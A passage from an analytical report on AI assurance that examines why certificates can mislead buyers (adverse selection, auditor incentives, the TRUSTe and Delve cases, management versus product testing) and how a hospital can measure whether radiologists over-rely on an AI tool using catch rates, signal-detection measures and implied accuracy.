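The example assumes that every developer applies. Under a voluntary scheme, a company with a strong reputation may not bother, while a company with a poor product may need something to reassure customers. Economists call this adverse selection. Suppose 40% of sound systems and 80% of unsound ones apply, and the auditor's pass rates stay the same. Then 252 sound and 144 unsound systems get certificates, so only 64% of certified systems are sound, compared with 74% of uncertified ones. A buyer should trust a certified system less than an uncertified one, even though the auditor is no worse than before.

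Edelman (2009), in *Adverse Selection in Online “Trust” Certifications*, looked for adverse selection among privacy seals on websites. He judged about half a million popular sites using automated tests from SiteAdvisor, a company that rated website safety. SiteAdvisor entered a new email address in each web form it found and counted the messages that followed. It also downloaded programs that the sites offered, installed them on separate virtual computers, and scanned for spyware. Edelman then compared the results for sites with and without a seal.

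| Seal | Certified sites | Untrustworthy among certified sites | Untrustworthy among other sites |
|---|---|---|---|
| TRUSTe | 924 | 5.4% | 2.5% |
| BBBOnLine | 287 | 1.0% | 2.5% |

Sites with a seal from TRUSTe, the best-known issuer, were more than twice as likely to be untrustworthy as uncertified sites. The difference remained statistically significant when Edelman compared only sites with forms or downloads, so it probably didn't arise just because TRUSTe's members ran more complicated sites, which can fail automated tests in more ways.

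BBBOnLine examined applicants more closely and required a satisfactory record of handling complaints. Its seal looks better in the table, but only three of its sites were untrustworthy, and the difference is not significant. Among sites with forms or downloads, Edelman's estimate for BBBOnLine is negative, but also not significant. So the evidence that BBBOnLine's stricter vetting worked is weaker than the evidence that TRUSTe's vetting did not work.

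The size of the TRUSTe gap also depends on which sites one counts. Of all 1,554 members TRUSTe listed in January 2006, 3.4% were untrustworthy.

TRUSTe (2006) rejected an earlier version of the study, replying that 12% of applicants failed to earn a seal and that every successful applicant first had to change its policies, practices or website. It also argued that SiteAdvisor sometimes erred toward rating sites as untrustworthy, while TRUSTe, as an accreditation program, would err in the other direction. TRUSTe reported that, of four bad sites Edelman had named, two had left the program, one had never held a seal and was on its list by mistake, and one was still certified.

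The required changes count in TRUSTe's favor, because certification could have improved sites that started out worse than average, which Edelman's comparison can't detect. That improvement matters less to a visitor, who needs to know how the site behaves now. The 12% failure rate is weaker evidence for TRUSTe. If applicants had resembled other sites, of which 2.5% were untrustworthy, TRUSTe could have excluded all the bad ones by rejecting far fewer than 12%.

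TRUSTe and SiteAdvisor also measured different things. TRUSTe's rules set no limit on how much email a site could send or what software it could offer, so a site could obey every rule and still fail SiteAdvisor's tests. Edelman, who disclosed that he sat on SiteAdvisor's advisory board, defended the comparison by arguing that users treat a seal as a general sign of good business practice. That seems likely, given how broadly people interpret labels on AI products. But TRUSTe's terms prohibited users from relying on its certifications.

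### When the client pays the auditor

An auditor has a reason to pass clients who pay for their certificates. Edelman points out that TRUSTe earned up to $7,999 a year from each site it certified and nothing from those it turned away. TRUSTe had received 3,416 complaints since January 2003 and concluded that none required a member to change anything. It answered that complaints had led to severe sanctions, including its public termination of the company Gratis Internet.

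An auditor that passes everyone should eventually lose its reputation and its clients. Edelman suggests that this may take a long time if some users learn slowly or never question the seal. Early members with good practices build up the seal's reputation, and worse sites can then benefit from it. TRUSTe's membership lists fit this account. None of its 61 members in July 1998 was untrustworthy by SiteAdvisor's later tests, compared with 1.8% in January 2000 and 3.4% in January 2006. Edelman had no tests from the earlier years, so he had to assume that sites had not changed their behavior since.

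A recent dispute concerns security audits. Many American companies won't buy software from a supplier without a SOC 2 report, in which an accountancy firm gives its opinion on the supplier's security controls. Delve, a startup founded in 2023, sells software that helps companies prepare for these audits.

In March 2026, an anonymous writer who claimed to work for one of Delve's clients accused the company of faking compliance (deepdelver, *Delve*, 2026). The writer alleged that Delve produced identical reports for its clients and wrote the auditors' tests and conclusions before any independent review. The writer also said that more than 99% of Delve's clients had used one of two audit firms over six months, and that its software supplied minutes of board meetings that never took place. A client's public security page reportedly listed safeguards as soon as the client first logged in, before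 it had done any work.

Delve denies the allegations. It says that it issues no audit reports, that independent auditors give the opinions, and that the material it supplies is standard templates, according to IANS's *Delve Allegations Expose Weak Points in Modern Compliance* (2026). In April, its founders called the posts a "coordinated smear campaign" that relied on fabricated claims and selected screenshots, according to MIT's student newspaper, The Tech (2026). By then, the startup accelerator Y Combinator had removed Delve, a move one founder described as "parting ways".

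The allegations remain unproven, as Corporate Compliance Insights stressed. Fortune's *Greenboard raises $15.5 million Series A to keep compliance from slowing down* (2026) still called them only allegations in May. Similar wording alone would not prove fraud, since companies with similar systems may need similar controls. Conclusions written before the auditor had seen any evidence would be much more serious, because such an audit would pass sound and unsound companies at the same rate. A buyer who was 70% confident before the audit should still be 70% confident after it.

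The TRUSTe and Delve cases concern privacy and security, not the accuracy of AI. They show how certification can go wrong, but not how often inaccurate AI systems receive certificates.

### Checking the company or testing its product

An honest auditor can also issue a certificate that has little to do with accuracy. ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard published in 2023, sets requirements for an organisation's AI management system (its policies, responsibilities and procedures for managing AI). To certify a company, an auditor checks that it has suitable procedures and follows them. The developer of the hospital's X-ray tool could assess risks carefully, record every complaint and review its work each year, and still sell a tool that misreads one image in five.

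Testing a product's output is a different service, and the British Standards Institution (BSI) sells both. In October 2026 it launched schemes for high-risk biometric systems, language model performance, and product risk management, according to *BSI launches AI assurance schemes spanning biometrics, LLMs and risk management* (Singal, 2026). The descriptions below come from BSI's list of services, *Artificial Intelligence (AI)*.

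| BSI service | What BSI examines | What a good result would mean for reliability |
|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 42001 certification | How an organisation manages AI | The organisation is more likely to find and correct errors |
| Assessment of language models | How a customer's adapted model performs against measurable criteria for quality, safety and fitness for purpose | The tested version met the criteria on the test material |
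| Biometric conformity assessment | Whether a high-risk biometric system meets the requirements of the EU AI Act | The system met the legal requirements, which include an appropriate level of accuracy |
| Risk management assessment | How a company identifies and controls the risks of an AI product | The company has considered what errors could do and how to limit them |

The language-model assessment comes closest to measuring reliability. Sims reports in *BSI secures accreditation to assess high-risk AI biometric systems* that BSI has temporary accreditation from the Dutch accreditation council for biometric systems.

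Even a small test of outputs can be very informative. Suppose an auditor gives each X-ray tool 100 images and passes those that read at least 80 correctly. A tool that is right 90% of the time would pass in more than 99% of cases, and a tool that is right 60% of the time would pass less than once in 10,000. A hospital that was 70% confident a tool was good could be almost certain after it was certified. Tools closer to the pass mark would need a longer test. The images must also resemble the hospital's own, and the developer must not have seen them beforehand.

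An auditor who passes 60% of such poor tools is therefore probably either not testing their outputs or using the wrong test images. Testing the tool directly would improve the certificate more than hiring more auditors or lengthening the checklist.

Some product certificates combine accuracy with other qualities. BSI gave its AI Performance Mark of Trust to the facial recognition company Corsight for meeting benchmarks in performance, accountability and governance, according to Biometric Update's *Corsight facial intelligence earns AI trust mark from independent UK standards body*. Using a single mark for all three makes it easy to assume that good governance means few false matches. A police force choosing such a system would also need the system's error rates with the force's own cameras and lighting.

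Management certificates are still useful because good procedures should carry over to the next version of a product, while a test result applies only to one version. If new X-ray machines reduced the tool's accuracy, a developer that monitored its customers' results would be more likely to notice. A hospital could reasonably ask for both certificates, as long as it didn't accept the management certificate as evidence of accuracy.

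### When the system changes after the audit

AI systems can change much faster than auditors can assess them. According to a 2021 survey cited by DSIT, certification under the Common Criteria, an international scheme for the security of IT products, took six months to a year on average. AI companies often replace their models within that time, so a certificate that took as long might arrive after the version it describes had gone out of use.

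Updates usually make a model better overall, but they can make it worse at a particular task. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Sol, for example, got worse on some questions about software. If each update made one sound system in 20 unsound and repaired none, the share of certified systems in the opening example that are sound would fall from 78% to 67% after three updates. That is below the 70% a buyer should have assumed with no certificate. The share among all applicants would also fall, from 70% to 60%, so the certificate would still carry some information. But a buyer who still assumed 78% would be overconfident by 11 percentage points.

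Retesting after every update would solve this problem, and repeating a test of 100 images costs far less than repeating a full audit. Developers may object that they release minor updates too often for an outside auditor to examine each one. A certifier could let them run the test themselves after minor updates, keep the right to repeat it on new images, and suspend the certificate if the results differed. At a minimum, the certificate should state the version tested, the date and the test conditions, so that a hospital can check whether it still applies.

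### The UK government's view of assurance providers

In its 2025 roadmap, DSIT admitted that the quality of AI assurance was unclear and pointed to several problems. People could already earn certificates of competence in AI assurance, but DSIT found the quality of these certificates hard to judge, and none came from an organisation accredited by UKAS, the national accreditation service.

Technical standards were also incomplete, so it was unclear what auditors should check AI systems against. DSIT warned that certifying audit methods too early could wrongly suggest that experts agreed on them.

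Auditors also struggle to get information. Some clients withhold it to protect commercial secrets, and others don't know what an auditor needs. Depending on the service, an auditor may have full access to a system's inner workings or see only the documents that describe it. An auditor who sees only documents can confirm that the developer claims 90% accuracy, but can't test whether the claim is true.

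*Risky Analysis* (2023), a report by the American research group World Privacy Forum, found that as many as 38% of AI governance tools may use metrics that could cause harm. DSIT cited this figure in its roadmap as evidence that some assurance tools on the market don't reduce risk effectively.

The World Privacy Forum reviewed 18 tools, mostly guidance, frameworks and scoring methods from governments and international bodies. It objected to seven because each mentioned, recommended or used at least one method that the researchers considered unsuitable. These included SHAP and LIME, two popular techniques for explaining a model's output, and an American rule of thumb for detecting discrimination in hiring, which some tools applied outside its original legal context.

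The figure is therefore a warning about official guidance, but a poor estimate of the share of commercial assurance products that are defective. Eighteen tools are too few for a precise percentage, and a document that mentions a flawed method may do no harm. The finding is still worrying because auditors are likely to follow government guidance. If that guidance recommends a poor metric, competent and honest auditors could all make the same mistake.

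Oversight of certifiers is improving, at least for management systems. Shortly before the roadmap appeared, BSI published ISO/IEC 42006, a standard for the organisations that certify companies against ISO/IEC 42001. It was meant to avoid a "wild west" of unchecked providers, according to Quinn (2025). The standard applies to certification, not to AI systems themselves (City AM, *British body tames AI audit frontier with world’s first global standard*).

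Soon after the roadmap was published, UKAS reported that seven certifiers were close to accreditation for ISO/IEC 42001 and 12 more were applying. Its assessors were observing certifiers at work in the UK, the United States, China and India, which is a better check than reading their manuals. BSI has since announced that it was the first to receive this accreditation from both UKAS and its Dutch counterpart. A company can now choose a certifier that a national body has checked, but the certificate still covers only how the company manages AI.

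### What makes auditors more accurate

One way to check auditors is to compare their reports. The American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA), which sets the standards for SOC 2 audits, tightened its oversight in May 2026. It was concerned about firms that relied too heavily on compliance software and produced identical reports, risk assessments and tests for different clients, though it did not name Delve. According to Journal of Accountancy's *AICPA guides peer reviewers to address SOC 2 risks*, such work does not meet professional standards.

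Accountancy firms already have outside accountants review samples of their work. The AICPA now warns these accountants that reviewing a single SOC 2 file is often not enough. If the risk seems high, for example because a firm finishes audits implausibly fast, reviewers may examine about five files from different partners and compare them with one another and with the previous year's reports.

The larger sample makes copying much easier to detect, because a reviewer who reads only one copied report has nothing to compare it with. If half of a firm's reports were copies and the reviewer chose five at random, the sample would include at least two copies 81% of the time. If only one report in five were a copy, that would fall to 26%. Comparing reports can only expose copying, so an auditor who wrote a different false report for every client would pass.

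To find false reports, somebody has to repeat the auditor's measurements. The best evidence that this works comes from pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat, where industrial plants had to hire private auditors to measure their emissions and report them to the regulator. Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, describe a two-year experiment with 473 plants. About half continued to choose and pay their own auditors. For the others, chosen at random, the researchers changed the system in several ways:

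- They assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- They paid the auditors a fixed fee from a central fund, so a plant could not reward a favorable report.
- Independent technicians repeated the measurements at a random sample of plants, a procedure known as back-checking.
- In the second year, auditors earned more if their reports agreed with the back-checks.

Under the old system, auditors regularly reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true levels were higher. Auditors under the new system were 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant met the standard. Plants responded by reducing their emissions by an average of 0.21 standard deviations, mainly because the worst polluters cut back.

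An equally large improvement would make the certificate in the opening example much more informative. If the auditor passed 12% of unsound systems instead of 60%, 36 of them would get certificates instead of 180, and a certificate would justify raising a buyer's confidence from 70% to 95%.

The Gujarat researchers did not retrain the auditors, so the gain came from changing their incentives. This matters for the UK, which has chosen to start with the skills, ethics and registration of individual auditors. Those measures could help auditors who don't know how to test an AI system, but they would do less about auditors who know a system is poor and also know its developer can replace them next year.

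We can't tell from the experiment which change mattered most, because the researchers introduced them together. The reform could also be harder to copy in AI certification. The plants were legally required to have audits, and a regulator could punish them for excess pollution. In a voluntary AI scheme, a developer who disliked a randomly assigned auditor could leave, and the developers of poor systems would have the most reason to do so. Random assignment and central payment would therefore work best where the law or a large buyer, such as a national health service, requires the certificate.

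Back-checks would be easier to introduce. In Gujarat, a technician had to visit a plant and sample its chimneys, and the pollution might have changed since the auditor's visit. If the certifier keeps a copy of the tested version, a second auditor can run it on new X-rays without a site visit. The hospital could supply those X-rays and learn how accurate the tool is on its own patients.

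## Which numbers show reliance outrunning reliability?

Reliance outruns reliability when, given a tool's actual accuracy, radiologists accepting its output more often does more harm than good. To judge whether this is happening, a hospital needs to know how often the tool is right on new X-rays and what radiologists do when it is wrong. Running the tool on new X-rays measures only the first, and the figures that assurance programs usually publish measure neither.

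### Why the usual figures miss the gap

| Figure | What it counts | How it can rise while more errors get through |
|---|---|---|
| Trust score | Attitudes | A mark on the login screen reassures radiologists |
| Adoption | People or departments using the tool | The children's ward starts using a tool that often misreads children's X-rays |
| Satisfaction | How much people like using the tool | The designer removes a step that made users answer first |
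| Training completion | Attendance | Staff finish a course that teaches only prompting |
| Certificates issued | Audits passed | Auditors pass more unsound systems |
| Overall acceptance rate | Outputs that users act on, right or wrong | Users accept more of everything |

All six would also rise if the hospital bought a better tool and taught its staff to use it well, so a rise doesn't show which of these things has happened.

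Annual developer surveys by Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, show use of AI tools rising while trust in them falls. The share of developers who used AI tools or planned to rose from 76% in 2024 to 84% in 2025, while the share who trusted the tools' accuracy fell from 43% to 33%, according to The Decoder's *Developers rely on AI tools more than ever but trust is slipping*. The share already using them rose from 62% to 79%, according to Stack Overflow's *A look back before we look forward* (2026). Part of that increase may come from a change in the question. Our World in Data's *Share of professional software developers using AI tools* (2026) notes that in 2025 Stack Overflow asked how often developers used the tools, instead of asking a simple yes-or-no question.

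Daily chatbot use also rose among American adults, from 6% in 2024 to 11% in 2026, while scepticism about AI continued (AP-NORC, 2026). *Human Purpose in Peril* (Rainie and Anderson, 2026) reports that 65% of US adults had used a language model in the previous week, up from 52% in early 2025. Half of adults were not confident that most people would use AI appropriately and effectively, and 39% of users said they were becoming too dependent on it for answers.

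These surveys don't show that people over-rely on AI. A developer who distrusts an AI tool but tests everything it writes may let fewer errors through than one who rarely uses AI and never tests its code. But people who distrust AI don't necessarily check its output. In the Reuters Institute's 2026 survey of news audiences, 44% of people who actively used AI for news trusted it, and only 4% regularly clicked through to the original sources, according to The Decoder's *More people get news from AI chatbots, but trust remains low*.

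Asking people how much they rely on an AI works only a little better. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), participants' self-reported reliance correlated at 0.43 with how often they followed the AI's advice, explaining about 18% of the variation. Even a perfect correlation would not show whether the advice they followed was right.

### Counting right and wrong outputs separately

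The simplest improvement is to report acceptance rates separately for right outputs (a1) and wrong outputs (a0). The catch rate is then 1 − a0. The overall acceptance rate mixes a1 and a0 and equals r·a1 + (1 − r)·a0, where r is the AI's accuracy.

Suppose the hospital's tool is right 80% of the time on images from the new X-ray machines, and the hospital redesigns the screen that shows the tool's readings. Later, the developer retrains the tool on images from those machines and raises its accuracy to 90%.

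| Per 1,000 X-rays | Before redesign | After redesign | After redesign and retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right readings accepted | 640 of 800 (80%) | 720 of 800 (90%) | 810 of 900 (90%) |
| Wrong readings accepted | 80 of 200 (40%) | 120 of 200 (60%) | 60 of 100 (60%) |
| Overall acceptance rate | 72% | 84% | 87% |
| Catch rate | 60% | 40% | 40% |
| Correct final diagnoses | 820 | 820 | 898 |
| Discrimination (d′) | 1.09 | 1.03 | 1.03 |
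| Readiness to accept (c) | −0.29 | −0.77 | −0.77 |

After the redesign, a manager who tracks overall acceptance sees it rise by 12 percentage points, but the number of wrong readings that radiologists accept has also risen by half, from 80 to 120.

Average accuracy does not show the problem either. The row for final diagnoses is based, as before, on the assumption that radiologists' own answers are right on 75% of the cases the tool gets right and 50% of those it gets wrong. The redesign then gains 20 correct diagnoses and loses 20, so accuracy stays at 82%. If losing a correct diagnosis does even slightly more harm than gaining one does good, reliance has outrun reliability.

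*Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) found a comparable pattern in an experiment. Overall accuracy was similar across designs, but participants who saw AI recommendations required less evidence before deciding. Expertise did not prevent this shift.

Since the tool was retrained, radiologists accept 60 wrong readings per 1,000. They accepted 80 before the redesign, so patients are safer than they were at the start, although radiologists still catch a smaller share of the wrong readings. With the old screen and the retrained tool, however, they would accept only 40. When the tool is 90% accurate, the new screen gains about 22 correct diagnoses and loses 10, so the hospital should keep it unless a lost diagnosis counts more than about twice as much as a gained one.

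Some researchers combine the two rates into a single score, which can hide what changed. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), explanations raised a combined score for appropriate reliance by 2.1 percentage points with one form of advice and 3.8 with another. But participants overrode wrong advice no more often with explanations (37.7%) than without (40.0%). The paper warns against reading the higher score as evidence that explanations helped people tell right advice from wrong.

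### Discrimination and readiness to accept

Users may accept more wrong outputs because they have become worse at recognising them, or because they have become more willing to accept any output, right or wrong. Signal detection theory separates these two causes. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) applies the theory to AI advice by treating right advice as the signal.

Imagine that each of the tool's readings strikes a radiologist as more or less plausible. Right readings seem more plausible on average, but the two groups overlap. The radiologist accepts every reading above some threshold of plausibility. Discrimination, written d′ ("d-prime"), is the distance between the averages of the two groups, measured in standard deviations. The criterion, c, is the position of the threshold relative to the midpoint between them. The standard formulas, as *Sensitivity or Criterion?*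 (2026) gives them in a study of language models, become:

- d′ = z(a1) − z(a0)
- c = −½[z(a1) + z(a0)]

Here z converts a percentage into a position on the bell curve, so z(50%) is 0, z(80%) is 0.84 and z(40%) is −0.25. Before the redesign, d′ is 0.84 − (−0.25), or 1.09. A d′ of zero means users accept right and wrong outputs equally often. A negative c means they accept outputs readily, and a positive c means they are reluctant to accept them.

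The redesign hardly changed d′, so the radiologists could still recognise errors about as well as before. But c changed a lot, because they had lowered their threshold for accepting. With 1,000 X-rays before and 1,000 after, the drop in d′ from 1.09 to 1.03 could easily be chance, but the change in c could not. The hospital should therefore look at what on the new screen encourages them to accept before it pays for a course on spotting errors.

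Subtracting one acceptance rate from the other would have given a different impression, because the difference shrank from 40 percentage points to 30. Some of that shrinkage is unavoidable when people accept more of everything. A user who accepts every output has a difference of zero, no matter how well they can tell correct outputs from incorrect ones.

In a small sample, users may accept all of the right outputs or none of the wrong ones, which makes z infinite. One common correction adds 0.5 to the number accepted and 1 to the total. *Socially fluent AI decouples conversational signals from source identity in online interaction* (2026) uses this correction when measuring how well people tell AI teammates from human ones. If radiologists accepted all 20 wrong readings, the corrected rate would be 20.5 ÷ 21, or 98%.

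No value of c is right for every system. Berger and colleagues show that a neutral threshold works best when the person and the AI are about equally accurate, and a negative one when the AI is more accurate. The break-even condition from earlier in the report gives a more exact answer, if radiologists' own accuracy doesn't depend on how plausible the tool's reading seems:

Best c = ln[(1 − r)·h0·w ÷ (r·(1 − h1))] ÷ d′

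In this formula, h1 and h0 are how often radiologists' own answers are right when the tool is right and when it is wrong, and w is how much a lost diagnosis counts compared with a gained one. With the 80% tool and equal weights, the best c is about −0.6, so the radiologists were too cautious before the redesign (−0.29) and too ready to accept the tool's answers afterwards (−0.77). If a lost diagnosis counts three times as much, the best c is about +0.4, so they accepted too readily even before the redesign. With the 90% tool and equal weights, the best c is about −1.4, so they could reasonably accept more than they do.

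### Measuring only changes of mind

Acceptance rates count cases where the user would have given the same answer anyway. Suppose two radiology departments each accept 720 of a tool's 800 correct readings. In the first, the radiologists already agreed with the tool on 700 and changed their minds on 20 of the remaining 100. In the second, they already agreed on 500 and changed their minds on 220 of the remaining 300. Both departments have an acceptance rate of 90%, but the second relies on the tool far more.

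Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, proposed two measures that require users to answer before they see the AI's advice. Both leave out cases where the user's first answer matches the advice.

- Relative AI reliance (RAIR) = cases where the user starts out wrong and switches to right advice ÷ all cases where the user starts out wrong and the advice is right
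- Relative self-reliance (RSR) = cases where the user starts out right and rejects wrong advice ÷ all cases where the user starts out right and the advice is wrong

Each measure runs from 0 to 1, and a perfect user would score 1 on both. A program has to report them together, because a user who always switched would score 1 on the first and 0 on the second.

Schemmer and colleagues tested the measures with 200 people, who judged whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake. Each person judged 16 reviews, saw an AI's advice on each one, and could then change their answer. The researchers chose the reviews so that half of the advice was wrong. For one group, the AI also highlighted the words that had influenced it most.

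| | Advice only | Advice with highlighted words |
|---|---|---|
| Relative AI reliance | 29.6% | 38.9% |
| Relative self-reliance | 71.9% | 69.5% |
| Trust in the AI (out of 7) | 4.45 | 4.40 |
| Accuracy after advice | 53.9% | 56.3% |

With the highlighting, people switched to correct advice more often, a borderline statistically significant difference, while their average trust stayed about the same. A trust survey would not have shown this effect.

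People who saw only advice mostly stuck to their first answer. They rejected 72% of the wrong advice that contradicted a right answer, but also 70% of the right advice that contradicted a wrong one. Schemmer and colleagues interpret the 72% (relative self-reliance) as a sign that people could recognise wrong advice, but the 70% counts against this. With highlighting, the two figures were 69% and 61%, which is somewhat better evidence that people could tell right advice from wrong.

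Berger and colleagues found similar reluctance in ten datasets with more than 41,000 judgements, on tasks from diagnosing skin cancer to spotting deepfakes. When people's first answer differed from the AI's, they adopted 34% of its correct advice and rejected 80% of its incorrect advice. These rates give a c of about +0.6.

The same people, who look reluctant to accept advice under the other count, seem to accept it readily if we count all the AI's outputs. Berger and colleagues assume that people keep their answer when the AI agrees with it. On that assumption, their figures imply that people ended up with the AI's answer for about 82% of its right outputs and 55% of its wrong ones, which gives a c of about −0.5. A program that reports c without saying which cases it includes could therefore use it to support either a campaign to raise trust or one to lower it.

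### Three definitions of appropriate reliance

Researchers have not agreed on how to measure appropriate reliance. Raees and Papangelis's *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* reviews 22 experiments that measured it and finds three competing views. Ten experiments used what the review calls the traditional view, which is based only on the advice and the final answer. Another ten used Schemmer's approach, and two used a "dominance" view, which is based on whether the technology's influence on a person is beneficial or harmful.

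| First answer | AI's advice | Final answer | Traditional view | Schemmer's view | Dominance view |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | Over-reliance | Not counted | Detrimental reliance |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | Over-reliance | Incorrect AI reliance | Detrimental over-reliance |
| Wrong | Right | Right | Appropriate reliance | Correct AI reliance | Beneficial over-reliance |
| Right | Right | Right | Appropriate reliance | Not counted | Beneficial reliance |

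These differences can greatly change the measured rate of over-reliance. Suppose the tool misreads 200 of 1,000 X-rays. On 100 of them, the radiologists make the same mistake on their own and keep their answer. On the other 100, they start out right but switch to the tool's wrong reading 40 times. Under the traditional view, over-reliance is 140 cases out of 200, or 70%. Under Schemmer's view, it is 40 out of 100, or 40%. One formula in the review divides the 40 harmful switches by all initial disagreements, including those where the tool was right. If the radiologists also initially disagreed with 200 of the tool's correct readings, over-reliance would be 40 out of 300, or 13%.

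These figures are all correct, but they measure different things. The 70% describes how often wrong readings end in wrong diagnoses, while the 40% describes how often radiologists abandon a right answer because of the tool. Comparing the over-reliance rates of two programs therefore requires checking the numerator and denominator of each.

Raees and Papangelis also found that 20 of the 22 experiments used lay participants and that most studies measured one-off interactions. We therefore know little about how professionals who use the same system for months would score on these measures.

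### Implied minus actual accuracy

Implied accuracy, which Khanna and colleagues worked out from medical students' changes of mind, expresses reliance and reliability in the same unit:

Excess reliance = implied accuracy − actual accuracy

Subtracting a tool's actual accuracy from the accuracy implied by users' reliance on it comes closest to measuring the gap directly. If radiologists change their minds as if the tool were right 92% of the time, but it is right 80% of the time, the excess is 12 percentage points. If retraining raises the tool's accuracy to 90% and the implied accuracy rises to 94%, the excess falls to 4 points, although the radiologists now rely on the tool more.

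Over-reliance and under-reliance can still cancel out in an average. Suppose radiologists treat the tool as 80% accurate on every patient, but it is right on 90% of adults' X-rays and 50% of children's. If three-quarters of the patients are adults, its overall accuracy is 80% and the average excess is zero, even though the radiologists rely on it too little for adults and far too much for children. *Dynamic Calibration of Trust and Trustworthiness in AI-Enabled Systems* (Liebherr, Enkel and colleagues, 2024) avoids this problem by defining trust in a system as calibrated only when it is calibrated for all users and all scenarios. A hospital couldn't test every scenario, but it could calculate the excess separately for each group of patients and each type of machine.

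### Which number matters for which decision

| Decision | Most useful number |
|---|---|
| Is the current arrangement safe enough? | Wrong outputs accepted per 1,000 cases, weighted by harm |
| Would staff protect patients if the tool got worse? | Catch rate |
| Did a course, explanation or redesign make people better judges? | d′, or relative AI reliance and relative self-reliance together |
| Should managers encourage staff to accept more or less? | c, compared with its best value at the tool's current accuracy |
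| Do staff overestimate the tool? | Implied minus actual accuracy, by type of case |
| Should people and the AI work together at all? | Final accuracy, compared with people alone and the AI alone |

Readers can calculate accepted errors, the catch rate, d′ and c if a program publishes the AI's accuracy, the two acceptance rates and the number of cases behind each. The remaining measures also require users' own answers, so *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* assumes that researchers know what each person would have predicted without the AI.

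Which arrangement looks best can depend on the number reported. Berger and colleagues compared ordinary AI advice with a procedure in which a person and an AI judge each case independently, and a second person breaks the tie if they disagree. They calculated the results from existing judgements instead of running the procedure. The procedure's overall accuracy was about 4.5 percentage points higher than with AI advice. It was 10.4 points higher when the AI was right, but 11.9 points lower when the AI was wrong, because the second person often made the same mistake as the AI.

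The AI was right 77% of the time, so the procedure did better on average. If losing a correct answer to a wrong AI counted three times as much as gaining one from a right AI, the advantage would roughly disappear. The procedure also needed a second person in 22% to 49% of cases, depending on the dataset. A manager would probably adopt it for its accuracy, but not if the goal was for people to catch the AI's errors.

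### When nobody is sure what the right answer is

Almost all of these measures require someone to decide which outputs were wrong. Sometimes later evidence shows this, as when a biopsy confirms a cancer, but often a panel of experts has to decide, and panels make mistakes.

Even a few labelling mistakes can distort the catch rate. Suppose radiologists accept 90% of a tool's correct readings and 60% of its wrong ones, so the true catch rate is 40%, and a panel mislabels 5% of all readings at random. If the tool is 80% accurate, the panel labels 230 of every 1,000 readings as wrong, but 40 of those are correct. Radiologists accept most of those 40, so their catch rate appears to be 35%. If the tool improves to 90% accuracy, nearly a third of the readings labelled wrong are correct, and the catch rate appears to be 30%. The hospital would wrongly conclude that its radiologists had become less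 careful.

A second panel could re-examine only the readings that the first panel judged wrong, which would remove most of this error with modest extra work. Where experts still disagree, the hospital can calculate the catch rate with and without the disputed cases and report both figures.

Text from a language model is harder to score because, as Raees and Papangelis point out, it often has no fixed right answer. But parts of it usually do. Two doctors may reasonably disagree about what a summary of a patient's notes should emphasise, but not about whether it gives the correct dose of a drug. A hospital can measure how often staff catch wrong doses, and use other methods to judge the quality of the summary. It can also plant errors for which it knows the correct answers.

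Reliance can't be compared with reliability for everything people ask an AI. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) notes that personal and moral advice may have no single correct answer. A program can count how often people follow such advice, but it has no measure of reliability to compare with that count.

### When accepting a wrong output is reasonable

A radiologist can accept a wrong AI reading without making a mistake, because the image may show no sign of the tumour and the tool may have been right on the last 50 similar cases. Schemmer and colleagues distinguish systematic errors, which people can learn to recognise, from random ones, which they cannot. If all errors were random, users would do best to always follow an AI that is more accurate than they are and never follow one that is less accurate. Their catch rate, the share of the AI's errors they reject, would be 0% in the first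 case and 100% in the second, regardless of their skill.

It is therefore fairer to compare radiologists' catch rate with what careful people can achieve with the same information than to judge individuals by a low rate. Suppose experienced radiologists with ample time catch 70% of the tool's errors, while the department catches 40%. Better training, more time or a better screen might close some of that 30-point gap. Catching the remaining 30% would probably require a better tool or another kind of scan.

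Implied accuracy also allows for reasonable mistakes. A radiologist who trusts each of the tool's readings exactly as much as its accuracy justifies will sometimes accept a wrong reading, but will have no excess reliance.

The catch rate matters to the hospital even if every radiologist behaves reasonably, because a missed error does patients the same harm either way. If staff can catch only 40% of errors, the hospital should not tell a regulator that human review makes an inaccurate tool safe.

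### When calibration is the wrong goal

Benk and Sokol (2026), in *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment*, raise a deeper objection with the example of a hiker who reaches a fork in the trail as a thunderstorm approaches. An AI recommends the left path because it is shorter, which is true. The hiker takes it, finds no trees to shelter under, slips on the wet ground and suffers a head injury. The hiker might have done better to wait, turn back or ask someone with more experience. But the advice was correct and the hiker was right to believe it, so the outcome would count as a success on every measure above.

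Benk and Sokol argue that calibrating trust suits "small-world" problems, in which people know the options, the possible outcomes and what they want. In "large-world" problems, they may know none of these for certain. Calibration also needs a stable standard of correctness, but an AI can change its user's goals during the conversation. They see deciding whether to trust an AI as only one way to handle uncertainty, alongside following a rule or proceeding in small steps. They want AI systems to help people work out what the decision is about and how to approach it, as well as what to choose.

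Benk and Sokol do not reject calibration altogether, and they admit that judging decisions by the process is difficult, since few people would call the hiker's choice a success. They argue that defining the decision more carefully, as the decision-theoretic framework does by comparing people with an ideal user, works only once someone has settled the options and goals.

This seems right, and it limits where a program should use these measures. Whether an X-ray shows a tumour is close to a small-world question, so the hospital can calculate a catch rate for the tool's readings. But whether an 85-year-old with a slow-growing tumour should have surgery depends on what the patient values and on risks that nobody can state precisely, so a catch rate for an AI's advice on surgery would mean little.

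The objection does not justify using trust scores or adoption figures, though. An auditor who certifies that an AI is accurate enough for its intended use assumes that its outputs can be right or wrong. If they can, a program can measure whether people accept the wrong ones. If not, the auditor cannot certify accuracy either, and higher trust in the AI's advice on surgery would not show that patients were choosing better. The hospital could instead ask whether patients had considered the alternatives and could explain how their choice fitted their priorities. It could also record those priorities before patients saw the AI's advice. This would show whether the advice had changed their priorities, but not whether the change was for the better.

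## How can a program collect those numbers in live use?

A hospital's computers can record each of the tool's readings, the version that produced it and the diagnosis the radiologist signed. These records are enough to calculate the overall acceptance rate, but to calculate a catch rate, someone also has to find out which readings were wrong.

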